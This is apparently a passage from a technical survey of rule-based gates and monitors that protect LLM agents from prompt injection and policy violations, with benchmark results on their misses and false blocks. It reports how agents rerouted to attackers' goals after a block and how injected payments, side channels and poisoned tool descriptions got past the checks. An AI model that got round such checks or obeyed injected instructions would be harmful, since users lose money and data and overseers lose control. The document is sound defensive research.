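A low miss rate for each step can become a high one for a whole task. Let b be the probability that a check misses a harmful step, and suppose a task contains H such steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss follows the same formula as the chance that one of several attack attempts succeeds:

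1 − (1 − b)ᴴ

With b = 0.05 and H = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 steps it is about 64%. To keep the chance at 5% over ten steps, the check could miss only about 0.5% of harmful steps.

Ray derives the same formula, explicitly assuming that all H steps are harmful, the miss rate is the same at each step, the misses are independent, and the check's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes next. If each step is harmful only with probability q, then qb replaces b. With q = 0.1, the 40% falls to about 5%.

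Independence is the most doubtful assumption. The chance of at least one miss in a task is 5% if the check always misses either all ten steps or none, and 50% if it never misses more than one. A written rule always gives the same result for the same call and facts, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked call. Varying the call brings the attempts closer to independence.

The formula also treats a single miss as a failure. That is appropriate for ten separate payments that each lose money, but not for a theft in which the agent must read a file and then send it, because blocking either step prevents the loss. If the check misses each step independently 5% of the time, it misses both in 0.25% of cases. A developer therefore needs to know whether an attack succeeds when any one step gets past the check or only when all of them do.

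False blocks accumulate too. If a gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, a task of 100 harmless calls has about a 37% chance of finishing without an interruption.

### Fewer misses, more false blocks

When a policy depends on a judge, the judge gives each proposed call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls that score at or above a threshold. The developer has to choose that threshold, and lowering it lets fewer harmful calls through but blocks more harmless ones. An ROC curve shows the tradeoff between these two errors across all thresholds.

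Ray applies a standard statistical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to this choice. For any given information and tolerated miss rate, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, which no rule or combination of judges using the same information can beat. Additional information may lower that minimum but cannot raise it.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, made up of 97 user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models didn't consistently do better. The judges read only the instructions, without a tool call or any history, so these figures don't measure how well they would judge an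 agent's actions.

An AUC also doesn't show how many harmless items a developer must block to reach a particular miss rate. Ray calibrated the open model Gemma-2-9B, which had an AUC of 0.813, to miss at most 10% of the attackers' goals. It missed about 1% but blocked 78% of the users' tasks. When calibrated to a 5% target, every judge blocked everything, partly because the sample was small. Each calibration used about half of the 35 harmful examples, and the method needs at least 19 to support a 5% target without blocking everything.

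Another of Ray's experiments shows that knowing where an instruction came from can help a judge. Ray built 123 pairs in which the proposed call and all the surrounding text were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that saw only the call would score 0.5 on this test. With the source included, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967, one with 3 billion scored 0.561 and one with 0.5 billion stayed at 0.5. The pairs are artificial, but they show that knowing the source can matter more than the threshold, and that a judge must be capable of using that information. Ray also found that altering the text a judge reads, without changing the underlying request, raised the miss rate of most of the judges tested.

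### Gates in a working agent

Ray then added gates to a running agent, a small open model doing AgentDojo tasks that contained indirect injections. Each set-up had 949 runs.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, low threshold | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

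The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls. Blocking the same share at random would let through about 10 of the 45 attacks if each depended on a single call, or about 2 if each needed two calls. The fall to 4 is therefore weak evidence that the judge recognised attacks. Task completion fell by less than random blocking would probably have caused, which suggests that the scores carried some information.

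The lighter gate had little downside, but its overall effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. The two gates used different judges and different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model was the better judge.

The drawback was clearest in the 560 runs on office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate blocked 85% of calls in those runs and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The same would happen in a company whose agents rarely encounter malicious instructions, because most of the calls a strict gate blocked would be ordinary work.

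Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray repeated 389 of the runs with and without the stricter gate, matching them by task and attack. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in 5 it succeeded only with it. After a block, the agent sometimes took a different path to the attacker's goal. With the lighter gate the numbers were 29 and 22, so the attacks that succeeded only with the gate offset most of those it prevented. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also reports that agents find other unsafe paths after a direct violation fails. It says the guarantees of runtime monitors such as AgentSpec cover one step or a short sequence.

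This limits what developers can learn from existing logs. Ray gives an example of two systems whose judges perform equally well and whose logs look the same when no gate is running. When a gate blocks a call, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Developers can't tell the systems apart by analyzing those logs, so Ray recommends running the same tasks with and without the gate and reporting attacks, completed tasks and blocked calls together.

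## Tests of rules written in advance

Researchers have written rules, or had a language model write them, and run agents under them to find harms the rules don't list and conditions that are faulty. The results range from three rules that stopped every payment to an attacker's account to one rule that flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in the category it was meant to cover.

### Hand-written rules for risky code

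Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs Python code. They gave the agent 750 harmful instructions from the benchmark RedCode-Exec, 30 in each of 25 risk categories, such as copying sensitive files or fetching a dangerous website. They wrote one rule by hand for each category. When a program broke a rule, AgentSpec paused it and the researchers decided whether the program could do harm.

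The agent declined many of the instructions and tried to run 422 programs. The published results by category add up to 333 flagged programs, or 79%. That figure understates how well the rules worked. They flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, missing default cases and duplicate keys, but Wang and colleagues read those programs and found that they didn't contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. Without these two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

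Of the 31 programs still unflagged, 22 used side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through the time a program takes to run. The rule for side channels flagged 3 of 25 programs (12%), while the other rules together flagged 330 of 339 (97%). An attacker can choose which weakness to use, so the 12% may matter more than the average.

After inspection, the researchers allowed 58 of the 333 flagged programs as harmless, including all 24 in the unsafe deserialisation category, which only unpacked a fixed piece of data and printed it. Precision was therefore about 83%. Recall was between 90% and 100%, depending on how many of the 31 unflagged programs could have done harm.

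The test favoured the rules because Wang and colleagues wrote them from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The 91% therefore shows how well a developer can write checks for known risks, and gives no estimate for risks that nobody described. The benchmark also contains only harmful instructions, so the test can't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. For example, one rule pauses any program that requests a page from a site outside an approved list and writes output. The rule checks the program's text without tracing where the data goes, so it could pause a program that fetches such a page and prints an unrelated message.

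A household robot was an easier case because it had a limited set of actions, such as picking up, pouring and throwing. Twelve hand-written rules covered 250 dangerous tasks, and the rule on pouring covered 96 of them. The robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without the rules and none with them. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, so it lost about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have finished.

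### Rules written by a language model

To reduce the work, Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. For the code agent and the robot, they gave the model a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules and a tenth of the dangerous cases, then tested its rules on the rest.

For code, o1's rules stopped 87.26% of the dangerous programs. Some rules failed because their predicates fitted the examples too closely. For instance, a rule meant to protect important configuration files recognised the files and directories named in the examples but missed similar ones.

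In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the robot. Elsewhere, they describe the 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped. That share is the recall, so the two descriptions contradict each other.

The arithmetic suggests that the two labels are swapped. The test used 225 dangerous cases, the original 250 minus 25 examples. Stopping 215 of them gives 95.56%, while no whole number out of 225 gives 70.96%. If the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks, their precision would be 215 of 303, or 70.96%. In that case, the rules missed few hazards, but nearly three in ten of their stops were false blocks, and a reader relying on the abstract could mistake their main weakness for missed hazards. The paper doesn't give the counts, so this is only a reconstruction.

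The paper has examples of both errors. One generated rule didn't check whether the robot was holding a lit candle, and another didn't classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. o1 made the opposite error when it turned a guideline against pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe into a ban on all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

In eight traffic scenarios for a self-driving car, hand-written rules prevented every violation and rules written by o1 prevented five. One of o1's rules applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

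### Nine attack goals and three rules

Rules are easiest to justify against attacks that look different but need the same kind of action. A rule on payments only has to check who receives the money, however an attacker words the instruction to send it.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where an agent manages a user's account and an attacker pursues one of nine goals through text the agent reads. They wrote a one-page policy and used a compiler, with the open model Gemma-4-26B doing the language work, to turn it into three rules:

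- A payment may go only to a recipient whom the user named or who already appears in the account's transaction history.
- A new password may come only from the user's own messages.
- The agent may not make a change that the user's messages don't ask for.

Seven of the goals depend on who receives a payment, so the payment rule covers them. The password rule covers an eighth. The ninth is to redirect a scheduled payment using a different tool, and the rule on unrequested changes covers that.

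Yu and colleagues express the idea formally. Let P be the set of yes-or-no tests that the gate can run on a proposed call, and let K(x) ⊆ P be the tests that are true of the call that attack x needs. Two attacks x and y belong to the same class if

K(x) = K(y)

The gate decides on these tests alone, so it needs at most one rule per class, however many wordings attackers invent. This argument applies only to classes that someone has written a rule for.

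Attacks succeeded in 134 of 288 runs (46.5%) without the gate and in none with it. The agent still tried to make the attacker's call in 122 runs and the gate refused it every time, so the improvement came from the gate rather than from a more careful agent. The rules also blocked attacks in which the malicious text claimed that the user had approved the payment, because the gate's facts come only from tool results and the user's own messages. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same rules reduced attack success from 44.1% to zero.

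That zero leaves out some lost money. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent followed an injected instruction to make a payment, and the recipient was already in the transaction history. These payments totaled $710. With Llama, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and the total was $41,250. The payments broke the policy, which forbids changes the user didn't ask for, but the gate's test for that clause counts any payment to a known recipient as requested. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a specific user request, but they haven't tested this.

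AgentDojo has no written policy, so the same people wrote the policy and tested it against known attacks. They also revised the banking policy once, after seeing it interfere with harmless tasks. The result is therefore better evidence that a few rules can cover many known attacks than that a company's existing policy would.

### When ordinary work looks like the attack

Yu and colleagues wrote policies for AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks as well, and compiled three or four rules for each.

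| Tasks | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The last two columns come from runs without any attack. The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. In Slack, the gate stopped every attack, but the agent could do little of its job.

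The central rule in the three added groups blocks an action if the user didn't name its target, such as a web address, a channel or an email recipient. In Slack, a user may reasonably ask for a summary of an article that a colleague posted. The agent finds the article's address by reading the channel, which is also how it would find an attacker's address. A rule that checks only whether the user named the target treats both addresses the same. According to Yu and colleagues, adjusting that rule won't help, though a policy could allow targets from a trusted source other than the user.

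The built-in AgentDojo defence most similar to a permitted list is a filter that selects the tools for each task in advance. On banking tasks, it reduced attack success to 11.8% and completion of harmless tasks to 58.3%, both worse than the results for the three rules. Repeating the user's request to the model did not measurably reduce task completion, but attacks still succeeded 31.9% of the time.

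### Which violations still got through

Yu and colleagues tested policies they hadn't written by using τ²-bench, a benchmark whose airline and retail agents come with policy documents. They compiled 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. They counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of 16 airline and 11 retail rules, because checking against the compiled rules would not have shown what those rules missed.

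Among calls that changed a booking or an order, the gate reduced the violation rate from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The most common violation was acting without the user's confirmation. If one "yes" can confirm several announced changes, the rate fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop.

The airline agent also made fewer changes with the gate, 116 compared with 353, but completed more tasks, 47.6% compared with 39.2% on a single attempt. That difference could be chance, but the gain was statistically significant when the agent had to complete a task two, three or four times in a row. A forbidden change often leaves the booking in the wrong state, which fails the task anyway. In the shop, task completion barely changed.

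The 43 violations that remained show which kind of gap was larger.

| Why the violation got through | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| No compiled rule for that clause of the policy | 3 | 26 |
| A rule exists but doesn't cover the tool involved | 0 | 13 |
| The rule should have blocked the call, but the live gate allowed it | 0 | 1 |

About two thirds had no rule. The 13 in the middle row are there because the compiler attached a rule requiring the user's confirmation to six tools but not to the one that changes a customer's address.

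These counts include only harms listed in the researchers' own checking rules. The compiler had drawn candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. If the checking rules also omit a clause that the compiler missed, nobody counts its violations. In an audit, Yu and colleagues found that their retail checks had implemented two requirements incompletely. After they fixed the checks, the measured rate under the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

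### Rules that can't work as written

A rule can address the right harm and still be useless. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of the 79 candidate rules that Gemma drew from the airline policy, and in 7 of the 53 from the retail policy. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. Gemma turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have progressed.

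The compiler detects such defects without a language model. It compares each rule with the tools' published input formats and with a table of which tools can satisfy which condition. In a test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. Candidate rules from a much larger commercial model had some of the same defects.

A defective rule that never takes effect is harder to notice than one that blocks too much. In an early version of the office rules, a predicate checked an input called `recipient`, but the email tool's input was called `recipients`, so the rule allowed every email. Five of the six links between a rule and a tool were inactive in this way, and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, about as often as with no gate. Fixing the same fault in the Slack rules reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also cut completed harmless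 tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the earlier version had completed some of them only while its rules were inactive.

Other defects are errors of meaning, which a comparison with input formats can't detect. A phone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found this error by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

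Replay and comparison can both fail when two people make the same mistake. The airline policy bars changes to basic economy flights but lets those customers change cabin. The compiled rule blocked both kinds of change, and so did the hand-written rule used to check it. All 228 of the gate's refusals looked correct when measured against the hand-written set. Only a review of individual refusals against the full policy revealed at least four false blocks.

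### Requirements that code can enforce

Hong and colleagues examined requirements for three agents in April 2026. Ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and simple checks were enough for about 70%. These checks include testing a call's arguments and requiring a set format, a fixed confirmation question or a standard reply. Another five requirements need a record of earlier steps or of where data has travelled. The other 26% mostly concern tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or common sense.

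A developer can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can check. For the rule against offering compensation unasked, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the offer until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but it would also block compensation for a customer who asked for money back in any other words. A developer can also make the order of a conversation enforceable by dividing the work among several agents, each responsible for one stage.

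They then ran the three agents with and without the checks.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable requirement, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The medical agent broke a requirement in 62% of runs when the simulated user was trying to make it do so. With the checks, violations fell to zero in every test, but the researchers counted only violations of the requirements they had encoded, and the checks refuse any call that breaks one of those. The count therefore excludes violations of the 26% of requirements that code can't enforce, and any harm the policies didn't cover.

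The gains in completed tasks were statistically significant for the car and medical agents, but the airline agent's gain could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the checks helped because an agent whose action is refused receives an error message explaining what was wrong and can try again. During an attack, retrying can harm the user. Ray found that some agents reached the attacker's goal by another path after a block.

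These results are consistent with the collapse in Slack. A customer-service agent never needs to cancel someone else's ticket, so a rule against it blocks no legitimate work, but a messaging agent often needs to open links that the user hasn't named. Before adopting a rule, a developer can ask how often legitimate work requires the action it forbids.

### Predictable rules and correct rules

Written rules are predictable, which makes them easy to audit. But Ravindran and Deochake (2026) warn in *ToolGuardian* that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete description of a tool produces the same wrong answer every time. A November 2025 review likewise traced failures of policy-based defences to poor coverage.

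ToolGuardian uses Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a program derives a verdict from listed facts. Its rules decide whether to admit a tool and whether to allow a particular use of it. The rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with several steps. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they treat the perfect score as evidence that the software matched its specification, not that it would cover real use.

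A more informative test removed the rules about combinations of actions from a second implementation, written in ordinary code. This version still handled all 12 single-action scenarios correctly, but it allowed four harmful workflows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool is harmless and the task permits each action, but the two actions together can move private records to an outside service, a harm that rules covering every individual action can miss.

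Whether the rules admit a tool depends on the information available to them about it. Ravindran and Deochake tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with unchanged descriptions.

| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Description and observed behaviour | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
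| The same, plus analysis of the source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones. Observing the tools' behaviour helped most. Source code analysis exposed another malicious tool, but it also led the rules to reject two harmless ones, including a terminal program that needed broad powers to work. The rules did not admit any harmless tool without restrictions at any level. With 16 tools, one different verdict changes a rate by more than 12 percentage points.

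### Rules for a single task

A company-wide rule has to allow everything that any task might need. Progent, a system for controlling an agent's privileges, can instead have a language model write rules for each request. The Progent paper reports that attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 39.9% to zero with hand-written rules and to 1.0% with rules written by a model.

Yu and colleagues reran the version with generated rules on the banking tasks, using Gemma for both the agent and the rules. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. All 16 successful attacks occurred in tasks where the user's request didn't identify the account to pay, such as a request to pay a bill the same way as last month. Rules based on such a request can't restrict the recipient. The rule on transaction history blocked payments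 to the attacker's account in the same tasks. In one of them, it also blocked the legitimate payment because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

ClawGuard, from Zhao and colleagues, combines fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, with rules that the agent's own model writes for each task. If a user asks the agent to summarize a blog and save the summary in a reports folder, the task rules permit access to that website and that folder. The user can review the task rules before they take effect. During the task, ClawGuard asks the user about any action that is on neither the permitted nor the forbidden list.

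The model writes the rules before the agent calls any external tool, so that malicious tool output can't influence them. Tool descriptions can be poisoned too, so a developer who copies this design also needs to keep them out of the rule-writing step.

Zhao and colleagues tested five models on attacks through tool descriptions, tool results and skill files.

| Attacks prevented | Average, no defence | Average, ClawGuard | DeepSeek-V3.2, no defence | DeepSeek-V3.2, ClawGuard |
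|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | 62.1% | 89.5% | 33.6% | 83.6% |
| MCP Security Bench | 75.9% | 94.2% | 27.9% | 85.4% |
| Skill-Inject | 56.7% | 86.7% | 25.0% | 77.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ClawGuard prevented every attack in all three benchmarks, though the model prevented at least 90% without it. Task Shield, which uses a model to judge whether each action serves the user's task, prevented an average of 80.0% of the attacks in MCPTox. Defences could add little against malicious web pages and local files, because the undefended models already prevented more than 92% of those attacks.

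These figures come from a setting in which the software denied every request for approval. In that setting, the agents kept 87.4% of their normal task success on tests of ordinary work. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95.1%, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure attacks with approvals allowed. Some of the prevented attacks would succeed if users approved harmful actions, so the 89.5% and the 95.1% don't describe the same system.

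Weaker models also wrote less precise rules. Without approvals, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of its normal task success and GPT-5.4 lost 8.1%. Zhao and colleagues also tested suspicious skills from a public repository. With the weakest model, ClawGuard raised the share of data thefts prevented from 41% to 67%, and the share of attempts to gain extra privileges prevented from 11% to 66%.

In some of the remaining failures, the attack influenced the agent's judgment without causing it to make a forbidden call. One skill contained instructions to skip the review of certain websites and give them a high score.

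### The work of writing and maintaining rules

None of these papers reports how many hours people spent on the rules, but they describe the work. For AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues wrote 43 rules by hand for code, the robot and the car. Each check took only a few milliseconds to run, so nearly all the effort went into writing the rules.

The compiler in NOMOS reduces the manual work of writing rules but doesn't eliminate it. Someone first has to program the predicates (34 for the three customer-service policies) and record which inputs each one reads. Compiling the airline policy then took 40 calls to a language model, which were free on Yu and colleagues' own computers and cost $1.02 with a commercial model. The compiled airline rules performed at least as well as the 16 hand-written ones, with 47.6% of tasks completed on a single attempt compared with 42.8%. Each new version of the policy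 has to be compiled again, and changes to the tools may require new predicates.

Some rules require knowledge that a programmer doesn't have. Hong and colleagues judged 34 medical requirements enforceable but left ten unwritten because they had no medical expert to supply details such as the right dosage units for each drug. They also added inputs to 12 of the 24 tools in the airline and medical tests, because the original calls lacked facts that the checks needed. For example, to confirm that a customer owns a ticket, the check needs the customer's identity as well as the ticket number.

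## Tests of checks that use stored facts and past behaviour

A rule can test only the facts that the software gives it. Hong and colleagues supplied more facts by adding inputs to tools. Other researchers have given checks access to a wider range of information, including a company's records, the origin of the data in a call, the agent's earlier runs and the user's request.

### A restricted file in a shared folder

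Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder holds an employee handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". HR had put the third file there temporarily. It is a planning document with guidance on pay, and only HR staff and managers may see it. Nothing in the file's name, its location or the tools' output reveals this, and the agent shares all three files.

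Nobody in this case is an attacker. The user is allowed to share files but doesn't know about the restriction. Liu is an employee, so a rule that keeps company files inside the company would allow the action.

Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy, a benchmark of cases in which the model doesn't see the fact that determines whether an action is allowed. It has 60 cases in which the obvious action breaks a policy and 60 safe cases that use similar actions on permitted files and people. In some of the risky cases, the recipient has left the company, or the user asks the agent to delete an email thread that matters to a current lawsuit.

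Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted all 120 cases. Human reviewers judged 304 of the 600 traces to be violations. On the risky cases, the models broke the policy 286 times out of 300 (95.3%). The prompt told the models to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised that figure.

Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced violations to 122 of 300 (40.7%). Violations ranged from 15 of 60 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 of 60 for GPT-5.4 nano. Some models evidently became more cautious, but they still had no way to identify which of three ordinary-looking files was restricted.

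### Content rules compared with company records

Wu and Gong ran two checks over the recorded traces. The first was a set of content rules that looked for patterns such as amounts of money and words such as "salary" in visible text. They offer it as a simple reference point and don't equate it with commercial data-leak prevention software.

The second check, Sentinel, uses a graph of the organisation's people, documents, projects and groups. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies the changes it would make to a temporary copy of the graph and tests seven conditions on the result. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user for clarification.

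In the onboarding case, sharing the folder would add a link from each file to Liu. The record for the reference sheet restricts it to an HR audience, and Liu's record lists him as an engineer. Linking the sheet to him would break that condition, so Sentinel blocks the action.

| | Content rules | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 122 of 304 (40%) | 267 of 304 (88%) |
| Safe traces blocked | 5 of 296 | 5 of 295 |
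| Accuracy | 68.8% | 93.0% |

The content rules caught 37% to 44% of violations, depending on the model. Both the content rules and Sentinel rarely blocked safe work, so the records raised recall without adding false blocks. But the paper is inconsistent about whether a request for clarification on a safe trace counts as a false block, so Sentinel may have interrupted more safe work than the table shows.

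Sentinel also tracks what the agent has read. In one case, the user asks the agent to summarise a partner document and an internal financial report and email the summary to someone outside the company. Reading either document is harmless, but Sentinel treats both as sources of the email and blocks it. It would block the email even if the summary left out everything from the internal report.

Sentinel missed 37 violations. Of these, 24 were in cases designed to be risky. In 10 of those, it asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong count as a miss because the software didn't stop the action itself. The other 13 were in cases designed to be safe, where a model did something the conditions didn't cover. Complete records prevent misses caused by missing information, but the conditions can still be incomplete.

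### Gaps in the records

The same researchers wrote the cases, the records and the conditions, and the records contained every fact the cases needed. Few companies could match that. Wu and Gong express the dependence as a limit. Let F(v) be the facts needed to recognise violation v, W the facts in the records and V the set of violations. The check's recall can't exceed the coverage of the records:

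coverage = |{v ∈ V : F(v) ⊆ W}| / |V|

This is the share of violations for which the records contain every necessary fact. A better rule can't compensate for a missing one.

To measure the effect, Wu and Gong randomly deleted people and documents from the records, 50 times at each level. Average recall was 86.8% with 90% of the entries left and 51.6% with half left. With none left it was still 20%, because one condition depends on the session rather than the entries. Recall was 100% with all the entries in place, compared with 88% on the reviewed traces, so these figures are a better guide to how quickly recall falls than to its actual level.

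Some records matter more than others. Deleting the record of one outside contact who appeared in many cases cut recall by 23.3 percentage points, while 8 of the 26 most important entries made no difference when deleted individually. Removing the labels that mark people and documents as internal or external reduced recall to 40%. A company with limited time would do best to check those labels and the records of its most frequent outside contacts first.

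### Rules on where data came from

Sentinel's treatment of the financial report is a simple way of tracking where data has travelled. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that lets any written rule use such tracking. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph and links two points wherever one may have influenced the other. Developers write the rules in Datalog, a logic language for deriving new facts from listed ones.

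Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside vendor, then a confidential internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE can block the email with this rule:

deny(a) if external(a) ∧ tainted(a) ∧ secret(a)

Here, a is the proposed action. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Secret is defined the same way for confidential data, so both labels pass through any number of dependencies. The same email would be allowed if it depended only on a public document. Checking only the recipient and the tool's name can't distinguish the two cases, because both calls can look identical.

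The rule combines Willison's three conditions for data theft and works without detecting the malicious instruction. But it can block too much, because FORGE links each message from the model to everything the model has read, since any of it may have affected the output. Once an agent has read a stranger's document and a confidential file, the rule blocks all its later emails to outsiders, including those unrelated to either document.

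Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first, adapted from a system called FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The second checks, for each action, whether the user asked for the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. All the agents in the table also used AgentDojo's built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

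| Added defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tools selected in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Rules on each action's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Rules on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

Judging each action by its own sources allowed nearly twice as many harmless tasks as judging the whole context, with almost the same security. But selecting tools in advance already stopped most attacks. Moving from that filter to the rules on origin prevents about two more successful attacks in every 100 attempts but loses about 11 more harmless tasks in every 100. That may be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments, but perhaps not for one that drafts replies.

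FORGE interfered much less with the agent's work where its rules matched the job. With FORGE, the share of τ²-bench tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. The median decision took less than a millisecond.

FORGE guarantees that the agent obeys its rules only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. It would have missed the recipient that postmark-mcp added after the call. Palumbo and colleagues also require a policy fixed in advance, so somebody still has to anticipate the harm.

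### How TraceAegis learns a normal run

TraceAegis derives its conditions from the agent's past behaviour, so a developer doesn't have to write them. Liu and colleagues designed it to need only a log of tool calls that records their order, inputs and outputs. It doesn't use the agent's instructions or reasoning, which a security team may not be able to see.

Their main example is a clinic's triage agent. A patient describes some symptoms. The agent calls one tool for the list of accepted symptom keywords and a second for the departments that treat those symptoms. It then fetches a checklist for the visit from each recommended department. TraceAegis learns and applies the pattern in five steps:

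1. **Collect normal traces.** A gateway between the agent and its tools records runs in which the request was valid and the tools responded as expected.
2. **Recover the order.** An algorithm gives each tool a level, starting from its earliest position in any trace, and adjusts the levels until they fit all the traces. The keyword tool is at level 1, the recommendation tool at level 2 and the department tools at level 3. Orthopaedics and psychiatry share a level because the agent may consult them in either order.
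3. **Split the traces into units.** A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need both departments. TraceAegis divides that trace into two units, one that ends at orthopaedics and one that ends at psychiatry.
4. **Summarise each unit's conditions.** A language model extracts the circumstances of each unit and merges units with the same sequence of tools. If past patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopaedics, the summary lists both symptoms as reasons for that referral.
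5. **Check new traces.** TraceAegis splits a new trace in the same way and looks for each unit among the known ones. If a unit is unfamiliar, it flags the trace. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their circumstances with the stored conditions and flags any mismatch.

A trace P is normal only if it passes both tests:

Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

Struc(P) is true if the order of tools matches past runs, and Sem(P) is true if the conditions fit. An agent that consults a department before asking for the symptom keywords fails Struc(P). An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes Struc(P), because the order of tools matches past runs, but fails Sem(P).

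With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had a precision of 96.7% on the clinic test when it split the traces into levels and units. Without this split, precision fell to 65.0% because the summaries mixed together the conditions for several departments.

### Abnormal traces found and missed

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files a manufacturer's purchase requests. For each agent they created 150 traces with an unfamiliar sequence of calls, for example because a tool's output told the agent to ignore its task. Another 150 had a familiar sequence but a wrong connection, such as back pain leading to psychiatry. They compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the traces without its profile. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3:

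| Agent and type of abnormal trace | Missed by the model alone | Missed with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, unfamiliar sequence | 30 of 150 | 9 of 150 |
| Clinic, wrong connection | 37 of 150 | 2 of 150 |
| Purchasing, unfamiliar sequence | 7 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Purchasing, wrong connection | 66 of 150 | 20 of 150 |

TraceAegis missed 11 of the 300 abnormal clinic traces and 20 of the 300 purchasing traces. The stored profile helped most when the sequence looked ordinary, which is also when a rule that checks individual calls has the least to test. The result depends on the model that writes and compares the conditions. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis missed 86 of the 150 wrong connections in purchasing.

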